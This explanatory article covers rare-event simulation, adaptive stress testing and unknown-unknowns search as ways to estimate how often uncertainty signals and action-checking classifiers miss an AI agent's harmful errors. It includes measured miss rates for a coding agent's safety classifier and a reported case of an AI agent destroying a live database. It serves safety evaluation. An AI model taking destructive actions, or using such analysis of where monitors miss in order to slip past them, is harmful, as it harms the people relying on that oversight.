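# Rare-event simulation and importance sampling for measuring how often uncertainty signals miss harmful errors

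## What a miss rate is and why ordinary testing cannot measure it

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events that are almost never observed in ordinary conditions, such as a neutron crossing a thick shield or two airliners colliding. The best known method, importance sampling, makes the event more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for that change. Physicists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s for nuclear shielding, and reliability engineers later applied it to structures and machines. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab describes how researchers now use it, along with several search methods, to test aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars.

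The same approach suits a rare failure in AI agents. The agent wrongly predicts that an action is safe, the uncertainty signal stays low when it should have raised an alarm, and the action does harm. The rate of this failure is hard to measure because a tester who tries actions at random may work for months without seeing one case.

### Agents that predict before they act

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes actions such as running a command or changing a database. Some agents use a component called a world model to predict what an action will do before they take it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for agents that operate a computer. A language model receives the state of the screen, a candidate action and a list of safety policies. It predicts the action's immediate and longer-term effects and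 lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent may act. If every candidate scores above the threshold, the agent must reconsider. The paper's motivating example is an agent that changes a computer's Python version to get a project running. The change looks harmless, but it breaks package managers and services that depend on the old version, and the repair can require reinstalling the system.

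A risk score like this is only as good as the prediction it is based on. If the world model wrongly predicts that an upgrade will be harmless, the score is low and the agent goes ahead. An uncertainty signal is meant to catch such errors by being high whenever the prediction is likely to be wrong, whatever the prediction is. One way to build such a signal is to make the prediction by two different methods and compare the results. The planner in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) compares the next state predicted by a language model with the one predicted by a small trained model, and poor agreement triggers a revision. Another way is to use the probabilities that the world model assigns to possible outcomes. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning experiments, uses such a probability to decide whether to run a program or rely on the prediction.

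Wrong predictions are common, and most of them probably do no harm. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model's explicit predictions about command-line tasks were right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after further training, so more than one in five were still wrong. In one of its examples, the model misjudged the order in which a mail server applies its settings and wasted time until the task ended. Occasionally the result is much worse. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

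So far, uncertainty signals detect failures only moderately well. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) combined 14 uncertainty measures to pick out an agent's failed runs and reached an AUROC of at most 0.73. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5.) *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's stated confidence does not consistently beat a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that several signals transfer poorly from one setting to another, and that some even point the wrong way. Earlier driving research had similar results. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained five networks to predict what other road users would do.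 Uncertainty scores were generally higher where the predicted manoeuvre was wrong, but disagreement among the networks, used alone, was a weak detector.

None of these results is a miss rate. An AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and usually over all failures, including trivial ones. But someone running an agent uses one threshold and cares about the failures that do damage.

### Definitions

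A scenario x consists of the situation, the action the agent proposes and the surrounding conditions, which together fully specify one test. The base distribution p(x) describes how often each scenario occurs in real use.

- A harmful misprediction, H, is a case in which the agent's prediction of an action's consequences is wrong and the action does harm.
- A miss, M, is a harmful misprediction for which the uncertainty signal stayed below its threshold, so that no alarm went off.

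Every miss is also a harmful misprediction. The miss rate is the share of harmful mispredictions that raise no alarm:

R = P(M) / P(H)

The missed-harm frequency, P(M), is the probability that an action involves a harmful misprediction and no alarm. All these probabilities are for scenarios drawn from the base distribution.

Choosing between two signals for the same agent, or setting the threshold, requires R, which measures how well the alarm works when a harmful error occurs. Deciding whether to use the agent at all requires P(M), because multiplying it by the number of actions gives the expected number of harms without warning. The two can move in opposite directions, since a careless agent with an excellent alarm may make so many harmful errors that it causes more harm without warning than a careful agent with a poor alarm.

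R is a false-negative rate, which is one minus recall. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured the recall of world models that predict whether an action will break a safety rule. Models with high overall accuracy often had weak recall, because most actions are harmless and labelling those correctly raises accuracy. This main warning also applies to R, although their positive class is any risky action, which is broader than H.

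The threshold trades misses against false alarms. A miss rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate, because an alarm that always sounds has a miss rate of zero. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a classifier in daily use that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and unauthorised, so it is not strictly an uncertainty signal, but its misses are counted in the same way. A fast first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first stage flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

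R is also easy to confuse with selective risk, which *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) defines as the probability of an error given that the score stayed at or below the threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure in an accepted prediction. The denominator of selective risk includes every action that raised no alarm, even the harmless ones, so when harm is rare, selective risk is tiny even if the alarm misses nearly every harmful action.

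### The cost of testing at random

Plain Monte Carlo is the obvious way to estimate a probability: draw n scenarios at random from the base distribution, run them, and count. Suppose the event of interest is A. Each test gives 1 if A occurs and 0 if not, with variance P(A)(1 − P(A)), so the average of n tests has a standard error of √(P(A)(1 − P(A))/n). Dividing by P(A) gives the relative error:

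relative error = √( (1 − P(A)) / (n · P(A)) )

For rare events the numerator is almost 1, so the expression is roughly 1/√(n · P(A)), where n · P(A) is the expected number of occurrences. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 occurrences, however rare the event is. For an event with probability 1 in 100,000, that requires about 10 million tests.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) derives the same requirement for car accidents. It cites an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some circumstances hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

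Observing even one failure can take more episodes than training the system did. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester sampling episodes at random would need about 330,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A tester who stopped at 50,000 would probably have seen none, which is what Uesato and colleagues mean by a false sense of safety.

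A clean record from random tests is only limited evidence that failures are rare. If n random tests produce no failures, the true failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with up to three failures per thousand actions, or 3,000 failures a week for an agent that takes a million actions a week.

Testers can find failures much faster with a directed search, but even a large collection of failures does not show how often each would occur in real use. The overview by the Stanford AI Lab separates three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A directed search serves the first two, but measuring a miss rate requires the third.

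### A database agent

Suppose an agent runs commands on a company's database and, before each one, predicts which records will change. Its actions fall into three classes: routine actions, such as look-ups and small updates; unusual actions, such as restructuring a table; and hazardous actions, such as bulk deletions on the live system. The figures in this example are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of 998,481 tool calls.

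| Class of action | Share of real use | Harmful mispredictions in the class | Share of those missed | Contribution to P(H) | Contribution to P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98.9% | 0.01% | 80% | 0.0000989 | 0.0000791 |
| Unusual | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0.0001000 | 0.0000400 |
| Hazardous | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 0.0002000 | 0.0000200 |
| All actions | 100% | 0.0399% | 34.9% | 0.000399 | 0.000139 |

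A class's contribution to P(H) is its share of use times its rate of harmful mispredictions. Multiplying that by the share missed gives its contribution to P(M). The true miss rate is 0.000139/0.000399, or about 35%. With a million actions a week, the company should expect about 399 harmful mispredictions each week, 139 of them without an alarm.

The signal works best on hazardous actions, where the danger is obvious, and worst on routine ones, where nothing looks unusual. Each routine action is very safe, but there are so many that they account for 57% of all misses. If an alarm is counted as "correct" whenever it stays silent on an action with no harmful misprediction, an alarm that never went off would be correct on 99.96% of this agent's actions, yet its miss rate would be 100%. Selective risk is almost as misleading, because when false alarms are few, it is only about 0.014% for the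 same signal that misses a third of harmful mispredictions.

The example also shows that R can rise while P(M) falls. If the developers fix the agent so that it never mispredicts a hazardous action, P(M) falls by about 14% and the agent is safer. But R rises from 35% to 60%, because the alarm used to catch most of the errors this fix removes.

A tester who does not know the table could estimate these values from random actions, but ten thousand actions would yield only about four harmful mispredictions and one or two misses, with a one in four chance of no misses. Estimating R with a 10% relative error takes about 470,000 random actions, and estimating P(M) with the same relative error takes about 720,000. For each action, somebody has to check whether the prediction was right and whether the action did harm.

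Testing more of the actions that tend to go wrong produces more harmful mispredictions, but it distorts both the miss rate and the missed-harm frequency. Suppose the tester runs 10,000 actions from each class. The expected number of harmful mispredictions is 1 among the routine actions, 100 among the unusual and 2,000 among the hazardous, and the expected misses are 0.8, 40 and 200. That is 2,101 harmful mispredictions from 30,000 tests, where random testing would have produced about 12. But the raw miss rate is 240.8/2,101, or about 11%, a third of the true value. Hazardous actions account for 95% of the harmful mispredictions, so the raw rate is close to the miss rate for that class, where the signal works best. The raw missed-harm frequency is 0.8% per action, about 58 times too high.

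More tests of the same kind would not help. They would only pin down the 11% more precisely.

Measured miss rates for Anthropic's classifier range from 5.7% to 17%. The 17% above comes from 52 dangerous actions in real sessions, while the same pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 11% for 1,053 dangerous commands from a controlled study, and 7% for synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety start-up, after Anthropic had hardened the classifier. The company warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Changes to the classifier between the two reports may explain some of the spread, but the 17% and the 5.7% come from the same version. The 52 real cases are the closest to actual use. They are few because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session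 and somebody has to notice and label it. Sampling error alone gives the 17% a range of roughly 9% to 30%.

A skewed test set is still usable if the tester knows how skewed it is. Let p(x) be the distribution of scenarios in real use and q(x) the proposal distribution, from which the test scenarios were drawn. Multiplying each result by the importance weight w = p(x)/q(x) gives it the influence it would have in real use. This correction depends on the test set containing enough of every kind of failure that matters. The equal-numbers test barely meets that condition, because only one harmful misprediction is expected among its 10,000 routine actions.

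## Adaptive stress testing and the search for likely failures

Reweighting cannot help if a skewed test set contains no failures, so a tester first needs to find some. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the three aims from the first section more precisely, as three tasks. Let F be the set of scenarios in which the system breaks a safety rule, such as "never hit a pedestrian".

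- Falsification: find any scenario x in F.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: find the scenario x in F with the largest p(x).
- Failure-probability estimation: find P(F), the total probability of all the scenarios in F.

The first task requires finding only one failure, and the tester need not know how likely it is. The second requires probabilities only to rank failures against one another. The third requires finding every part of F that carries much probability, including parts where each scenario is individually rare. The survey covers optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning for the first two tasks, and importance sampling for the third.

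Falsification alone is often too easy to be useful. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment, and a tester learns little from that. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead looks for failures that could plausibly happen.

### How the search works

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The system under test runs in a simulator with a model of its surroundings. At each time step the learning program, acting as an adversary, chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's pace. The simulator applies the disturbance, and the tested system responds. The simulator then reports how likely that disturbance is in normal operation, whether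 a failure has occurred, and how close the run has come to one. A run ends at a failure or after a fixed number of steps. The starting situation and the sequence of disturbances make up one scenario.

The tester can treat the tested system as a black box, but the model of the system's surroundings must assign a probability to every disturbance.

The adversary's reward has three parts:

- For each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is zero for a certain event and more negative for a less likely one.
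- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it pays a penalty equal to the remaining distance to failure, for example the closest distance between two aircraft.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Among runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest total reward. The penalty helps mainly before the search has found any failure, because it gives a near miss a higher score than a run that came nowhere near failure.

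Suppose a car approaches a crossing in a simulation that lasts three steps. At each step, a pedestrian walks steadily with probability 0.9, hurries with probability 0.09, or swerves towards the car with probability 0.01. These probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Pedestrian's behaviour | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Total reward, no bonus | Total reward, bonus of 10 |
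|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, steady, steady | Crash | 0.0729 | −2.62 | −2.62 | 7.38 |
| Steady, swerve, steady | Crash | 0.0081 | −4.82 | −4.82 | 5.18 |
| Steady, steady, steady | Car passes 3 metres away | 0.729 | −0.32 | −3.32 | −3.32 |

The first two sequences both cause a crash. The one with the hurrying pedestrian is nine times as likely, so its reward is 2.20 higher, the logarithm of 9. The last two columns show that without the bonus, the harmless run would outrank the crash with the swerve, because a penalty of 3 lowers the reward less than an unlikely disturbance does. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gets the same result by giving failures a reward of zero and every run without a failure a very large penalty, so that even a very unlikely failure outranks any safe run.

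### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, which detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The prototype came as a compiled program, so the testers could not read its internal state or reset it to an earlier moment. Their adversary therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. A given seed always produces the same disturbance from the same state, so replaying a sequence of seeds from the start returns the simulator to the same state.

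The adversary chose its seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried. At each branching point it follows the seed with the highest value of

Q + c · √(log N / n)

Here Q is the average reward that followed when the search chose this seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the search has tried this seed, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds the search has rarely tried. The search also occasionally adds new seeds. When a run goes beyond the recorded tree, it continues with random seeds to the end, and its reward updates Q for every recorded seed along the way.

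Each encounter began with aircraft in positions likely to bring them close together. For two aircraft, the starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots flew at random until they received an instruction. They obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs per encounter. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain Monte Carlo found no near-collisions.

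Several near-collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first instruction, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and then identical instructions, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures happened only when pilots flew hard against an instruction before obeying it, which Lee and colleagues considered very rare in practice.

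### Finding where one system fails and another does not

A new system can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. Differential AST searches for such situations. It runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The disturbances are the same while the two systems behave alike, but can differ once their behaviour diverges. The adversary receives a bonus if the tested system fails and an equal penalty if the baseline fails. Its reward also increases as the tested system gets closer to failure and the baseline gets farther from it, and includes the log-probabilities from both simulators.

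Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for cases in which ACAS X led to a near-collision and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best sequences from each encounter. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 met the criterion, and they came from 10 encounters. A search for the reverse, in which TCAS led to a near-collision and ACAS X did not, found 39 cases from 22 encounters. One weakness of ACAS X was that it tended to alert later than TCAS. Later alerts spare pilots many needless warnings, but leave less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

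The result agrees in direction with ordinary large-scale simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. But the figures 39 and 28 only compare search results and do not measure relative risk. The same design could compare two uncertainty signals on one agent by giving the search a bonus for any harmful misprediction that the new signal misses and the old one catches.

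### Cars at pedestrian crossings

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method, previously used on aircraft, to cars. In the simulation, a car approaches a crossing at about 25 miles per hour. The adversary controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The driving program is known to be unsafe because it ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road.

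The study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to take the state of the simulation and output a bell-shaped distribution. The adversary draws the next disturbance from that distribution. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to make high-reward disturbances more likely. In all three versions of the scenario, the network found more probable crashes than tree search did, using 0.8 to 1 million simulator steps. Tree search used between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion, but Koren and colleagues multiplied its average count by 100 to allow for repeated runs, so the gap for a single run is much smaller.

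Two of the three crash scenarios were of little use to the car's designers because the pedestrian was to blame. In the third, the pedestrian walked almost normally and the car was at fault for not monitoring the kerb. The study addresses this by narrowing the definition of failure to crashes for which the car is responsible. The definition of a harmful misprediction similarly narrows what counts as a failure for an AI agent, because it excludes harm that the agent correctly predicted.

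These searches covered one starting position at a time. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a single network across a range of starting positions and speeds, described by five numbers. They halved the range of each number to get 32 cells, and ran the older methods from the centre of each cell. Tree search found a crash from 21 of the centres, and networks trained separately for each centre found one from 29 or 30. The single network found crashes from only 25 centres, but it found one in all 32 cells when the simulation could start anywhere in the cell. Its most likely crash did not start at any of the centres, so testing only from the centres would have missed it.

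The pedestrian studies so far could use the distance between the car and the pedestrian to measure how close each run came to failure. Many systems have no such measure, and without one the step rewards can steer the search away from failures, since they are highest when nothing unusual happens. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tried Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for video games in which rewards are very rare. It records points reached in earlier runs, returns to a promising one by replaying the actions that led there, and explores onwards. In a 50-step crossing scenario with no distance measure, deep reinforcement learning found no crash in 100 rounds of training, while tree search and Go-Explore both did. With the time step halved and the number of steps doubled to 100, only Go-Explore found a crash.

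Go-Explore is better at reaching a failure than at finding a likely one. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore improved its results with the backward algorithm, which starts from a run that ended in a known failure. It first trains a network from a point near the end of that run, where a crash is a few steps away. It then moves the starting point back in stages until the network can cause a crash from the beginning of the run. The network tries variations as it trains, so it can find a more likely crash than the original. The backward algorithm improved on the failures found by all three search methods.

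Adaptive stress testing can also transfer failures from a crude simulator to a detailed one. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found crashes this way using 4.7% to 44.1% of the detailed-simulator steps that a direct search needed. This saves compute overall only if the crude simulator takes much less compute to run. In one comparison, the two simulators together took 45,360 steps, slightly more than the 44,800 in the direct search.

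### Perception in the rain

A car can also fail because it mispredicts what other vehicles will do, which is closer to the errors of an AI agent's world model. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) tested software that detects other vehicles, tracks them and predicts their paths. They added simulated rain to laser scanner data from 123 scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded on real drives in clear weather. The simulated rain removed some of the scanner's measurements, distorted others and added false reflections from raindrops. They counted a tracking failure when the software lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, and a prediction failure when its five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle really went.

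In heavy rain (20 to 40 millimetres an hour), AST found a failure in 51.2% of the scenes, while random search with the same number of runs found one in 25.1%. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. In one scene, a vehicle in the next lane was accelerating straight ahead, but the rain made the software predict that it would turn across the car's path. An error like that could make the car brake hard for no reason.

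The researchers also tried an adversarial attack that deletes the laser measurements a detector relies on most. It found failures in 69.1% of the scenes, but it removed a far larger share of the measurements of each vehicle than real rain is likely to. The attack therefore works well for falsification but poorly for predicting which failures a car would meet on the road.

When Delecki and colleagues counted both kinds of failure, every failure they found was a tracking failure. The software lost track of the vehicle before it could make a bad prediction. Prediction failures appeared only when they ran a separate search that ignored tracking. In that search, AST found prediction failures in 29.3% of the scenes, and random search found them in 21.9%. A search that accepts several kinds of failure may therefore report only the kind that is easiest to find. The same concern applies to AI agents,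 since researchers have also used AST on planners built on language models.

### Why a list of failures gives no rate

The share of adaptive stress testing (AST) runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from its flight plan. They counted a failure when the length of a predicted turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. AST produced 4,394 failures in 5,000 runs (88%), while random sampling from the same model of flight plans and winds produced 5 (0.1%). Only the 0.1% estimates a failure rate, and it applies to simulated flight plans. Another 5,000 samples, from a database of real routes, produced no failures.

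Many of the 4,394 failures were repeats. From about the 500th run, the search focused on finding more likely versions of failures it had already found, so some differed only slightly from one another. The number of failures in such a list that had raised an alarm would depend mostly on which failure the search happened to focus on.

Counting encounters or scenes instead of runs avoids the repeats, but still doesn't give a failure rate. The 18% in the aircraft study is the share of encounters in which the search found at least one near-collision. That share rose with more computing time, which has no effect on the rate in real flight. Lee and colleagues also cite ordinary simulations of nearly 6 million encounters from the same radar-based model, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about a thousandth of the 18%.

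The probability of the most likely failure also doesn't determine how often failures occur overall. Koren and colleagues point out that it is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. But many failures that are each unlikely can still have a large total probability. Take the database agent from the first section, whose missed-harm frequency is 0.000139. Suppose that its misses on hazardous actions come from five recurring scenarios, each with probability 0.000004, and that every other miss comes from a much rarer scenario. The misses on routine actions might come from 10,000 scenarios with a probability of about 0.000000008 each. A perfect search for the most likely miss would return one of the five hazardous scenarios, which accounts for only 3% of the missed-harm frequency. All five together account for 14%, while the routine scenarios account for 57%.

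The scores from a search are often not probabilities. Lee and colleagues give one near-collision a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this is a probability density, whose size depends on the units of measurement, so multiplying it by the number of flights would not give an expected number of collisions. In the pedestrian studies, the reward used a measure of each disturbance's distance from the average in place of its probability.

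A search that finds nothing gives no upper limit on the failure rate. The rule that n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n holds only for random draws from the base distribution. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it. Koren and colleagues say that AST does not aim to estimate the total probability of failure. They add that starting from failures in a crude simulator could cause a serious underestimate, because some failures in the detailed simulator may have no counterpart in the crude one.

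Correcting for the skew would require the importance weight w = p(x)/q(x) for each scenario. AST tracks p(x), or a stand-in for it, because the reward depends on it, but it does not record q(x), the probability that the search would generate that scenario. In tree search, q changes after every run, and most runs begin with a fixed series of choices, so q is zero for most scenarios in those runs. A neural network that outputs a distribution is easier to use, because a tester can stop training it, record the density of every draw, including those that lead to no failure, and use it as a proposal distribution for importance sampling.

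## Searching for errors that raise no alarm

Adaptive stress testing (AST), as described so far, counts a crash as a failure no matter how much warning came before it. To test the alarm, the search has to target misses, which are harmful mispredictions that raise no alarm.

### Combining harm with a silent alarm

Let u(x) be the signal's score in scenario x, and t the alarm threshold. The most-likely-failure task then becomes:

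find the x with the largest p(x), among scenarios where H occurs and u(x) < t

AST can do this with a small change to its reward. The adversary still receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, but it gets the final bonus only for a miss. Any other run ends with a penalty of

d(x) + λ · max(0, u(x) − t)

Here d(x) is the remaining distance to a harmful misprediction, which is zero if one occurred, and the constant λ puts the two terms on a common scale. Once the search has found a harmful misprediction that set off the alarm, the second term steers it towards versions of the same scenario in which the signal is lower.

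Searching for only one of the two conditions returns different cases than searching for both. Suppose the database agent from the first section has an alarm threshold of 0.5, and a tester compares four commands. The agent predicted that none of them would cause damage. The figures are invented.

| Command | Records damaged | Uncertainty score | Search that ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a backup in an unfamiliar format | 0 | 0.95 | Highest uncertainty |
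| Bulk deletion on the live system, mistaken for the test system | 5,000,000 | 0.80 | Greatest harm |
| Price update that also alters archived orders | 3,000 | 0.10 | Harm without an alarm |
| Look-up of one customer | 0 | 0.02 | Lowest uncertainty |

A search for high uncertainty returns fewer misses as it improves, because high uncertainty sets off the alarm. A search for harm alone tends to return obvious dangers, such as the agent's hazardous actions, where the alarm catches 90% of harmful mispredictions.

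Many uncertainty signals are available before the action runs, so a tester can score a large pool of scenarios first, discard those above the threshold, and run only the rest. This alone saves few runs, because alarms are rare and nearly every scenario stays in the pool. The tester still has to choose among thousands of confident predictions, using some criterion other than confidence.

### Unknown unknowns

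Machine-learning researchers have worked on nearly the same problem since 2011, under the name "unknown unknowns". *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, used the term for cases in which a model is confident but wrong, and "known unknowns" for cases in which the model's low confidence gives some warning. Their example was a company that screens web pages for hate speech to keep advertisements from appearing beside it. If the classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, the company usually never finds out. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so if the classifier catches 95% of hateful pages, a tester would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed.

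The usual shortcut of checking the model's least confident predictions misses unknown unknowns, which are errors made with high confidence. Deployed systems often have the same gap. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photo classifier that sends a picture for human review only when it is unsure whether the picture shows a cat. Records of such reviews will contain few confident errors, however many the system makes.

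Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find web pages that a classifier had misclassified. Workers earned up to 50 cents per page, with more money for errors the classifier was more confident about. An early version of the task accepted both hateful pages marked as harmless and harmless pages marked as hateful. Workers mostly submitted the second kind because they were easier to find, so the researchers split the task in two.

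In the final version, 27% of the pages workers submitted for the hate-speech classifier were errors, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. The errors also seemed to fall into coherent groups, which later methods exploit.

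Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, replaced the workers' intuition with an algorithm. It needs only the model's answers and confidence scores, and an "oracle", usually a person, who can supply the true answer for a limited number of cases. The tester chooses one answer for which errors are costly, and keeps only the cases where the model gave that answer with confidence above 0.65. The algorithm then works in two steps:

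- It partitions these cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description.
- It treats the groups as the arms of a "multi-armed bandit", a standard model of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. After asking the oracle about one case from each group, it chooses each further group much as the tree search in the previous section chose seeds, by average payoff plus a bonus for rarely tried options.

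The reward is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for the oracle's time. Unlike in the tree search, checking a case removes it from its group, so a group with many confident errors gradually runs out of them. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to old results from groups it has sampled since.

In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so that it tended to call pale dogs cats. The algorithm checked the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs often and the group of white cats rarely. Its choices came closer to the best possible sequence than random checking or checking the least confident predictions did. But the researchers had created the blind spots in three of their four datasets by removing whole subgroups from the training data, so errors in those datasets were bound to cluster. If a world model's harmful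 errors are scattered, or if the recorded features do not distinguish them, the method has no advantage over blind search, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge.

People and algorithms can also search for these errors together. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) uses an algorithm to learn simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then has crowd workers look for cases that contradict a rule.

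### Many errors or many kinds of error

A bandit that finds a group of inputs with many errors keeps sampling from it. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) gives an example from a set of cat and dog pictures, where most of the first five errors found by an ideal bandit strategy were striped tabby cats near a cage. With the database agent, a bandit would likewise keep sampling hazardous actions, where misses are most concentrated, although most misses in real use come from routine actions.

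Bansal and Weld proposed to reward a set of discovered errors for how well it covers the cases the model is likely to meet:

U = Σ c(x) · max s(x, e)

The sum runs over all the confident predictions in a test sample, c(x) is the model's confidence in case x, and s(x, e) is the similarity between x and a discovered error e. For each case, only the most similar discovered error counts, so a second tabby by a cage adds almost nothing, while an error in a crowded, unexplored part of the sample adds a lot. At each step, the algorithm checks the case with the largest expected gain, using the error rates observed so far in each group. It beat bandit methods on this measure in four datasets, and came "within 60.9%" of a search that was given the location of every error in advance. Because the sample represents expected use, an error in a common situation scores higher than one in a rare situation.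 This makes coverage more useful than a count of errors for estimating a miss rate, although it still measures similarity and not probability.

This measure is flawed too, because it rewards finding errors that lie near confident predictions, even if the errors themselves were made with low confidence. Such errors are easy to find. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reran the comparison with 1,000 random samples from each of the same four datasets. Checking the least confident predictions above the 0.65 cut-off achieved higher coverage scores than Bansal and Weld's algorithm on all four.

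Maurer and Bennette also objected to the cut-off. If a model is 65% confident and its confidence is accurate, it should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding such errors reveals no fault in the confidence score. They instead divide the number of errors found by the number the model's confidence implies, which is the sum of (1 − c) over the cases checked, where c is the model's confidence in each case. Ten predictions made with 90% confidence should include one error, so finding three gives a ratio of 3. They built a search that favours highly confident errors and spreads out the errors it finds. On the cat and dog pictures, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On two of the other datasets, the methods were about equal.

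Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, found a better guide to high-confidence errors than confidence itself for some image classifiers. To estimate the smallest change to a picture that flips its label, they start with a heavily altered version that the classifier labels differently. They then move it back towards the original in small random steps, keeping only steps that preserve the different label. More confident predictions usually need larger changes, so the "adversarial distance" is the size of the change minus the size typical for predictions of that confidence. The search checks the pictures with the lowest values first, because their predictions look secure but are easy to overturn.

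They compared five methods in 1,000 trials per dataset, with 50 checks in each trial. On the cat and dog pictures, the new method had found about four times as many errors as the classifier's confidence predicted after 20 checks, and more than twice as many after 50. The other four methods (the bandit, the coverage search, random checking and low-confidence checking) found about as many as predicted. All five methods found errors that were about equally spread out, which removes much of the case for the coverage search on these data. Low-confidence checking still found more errors in total.

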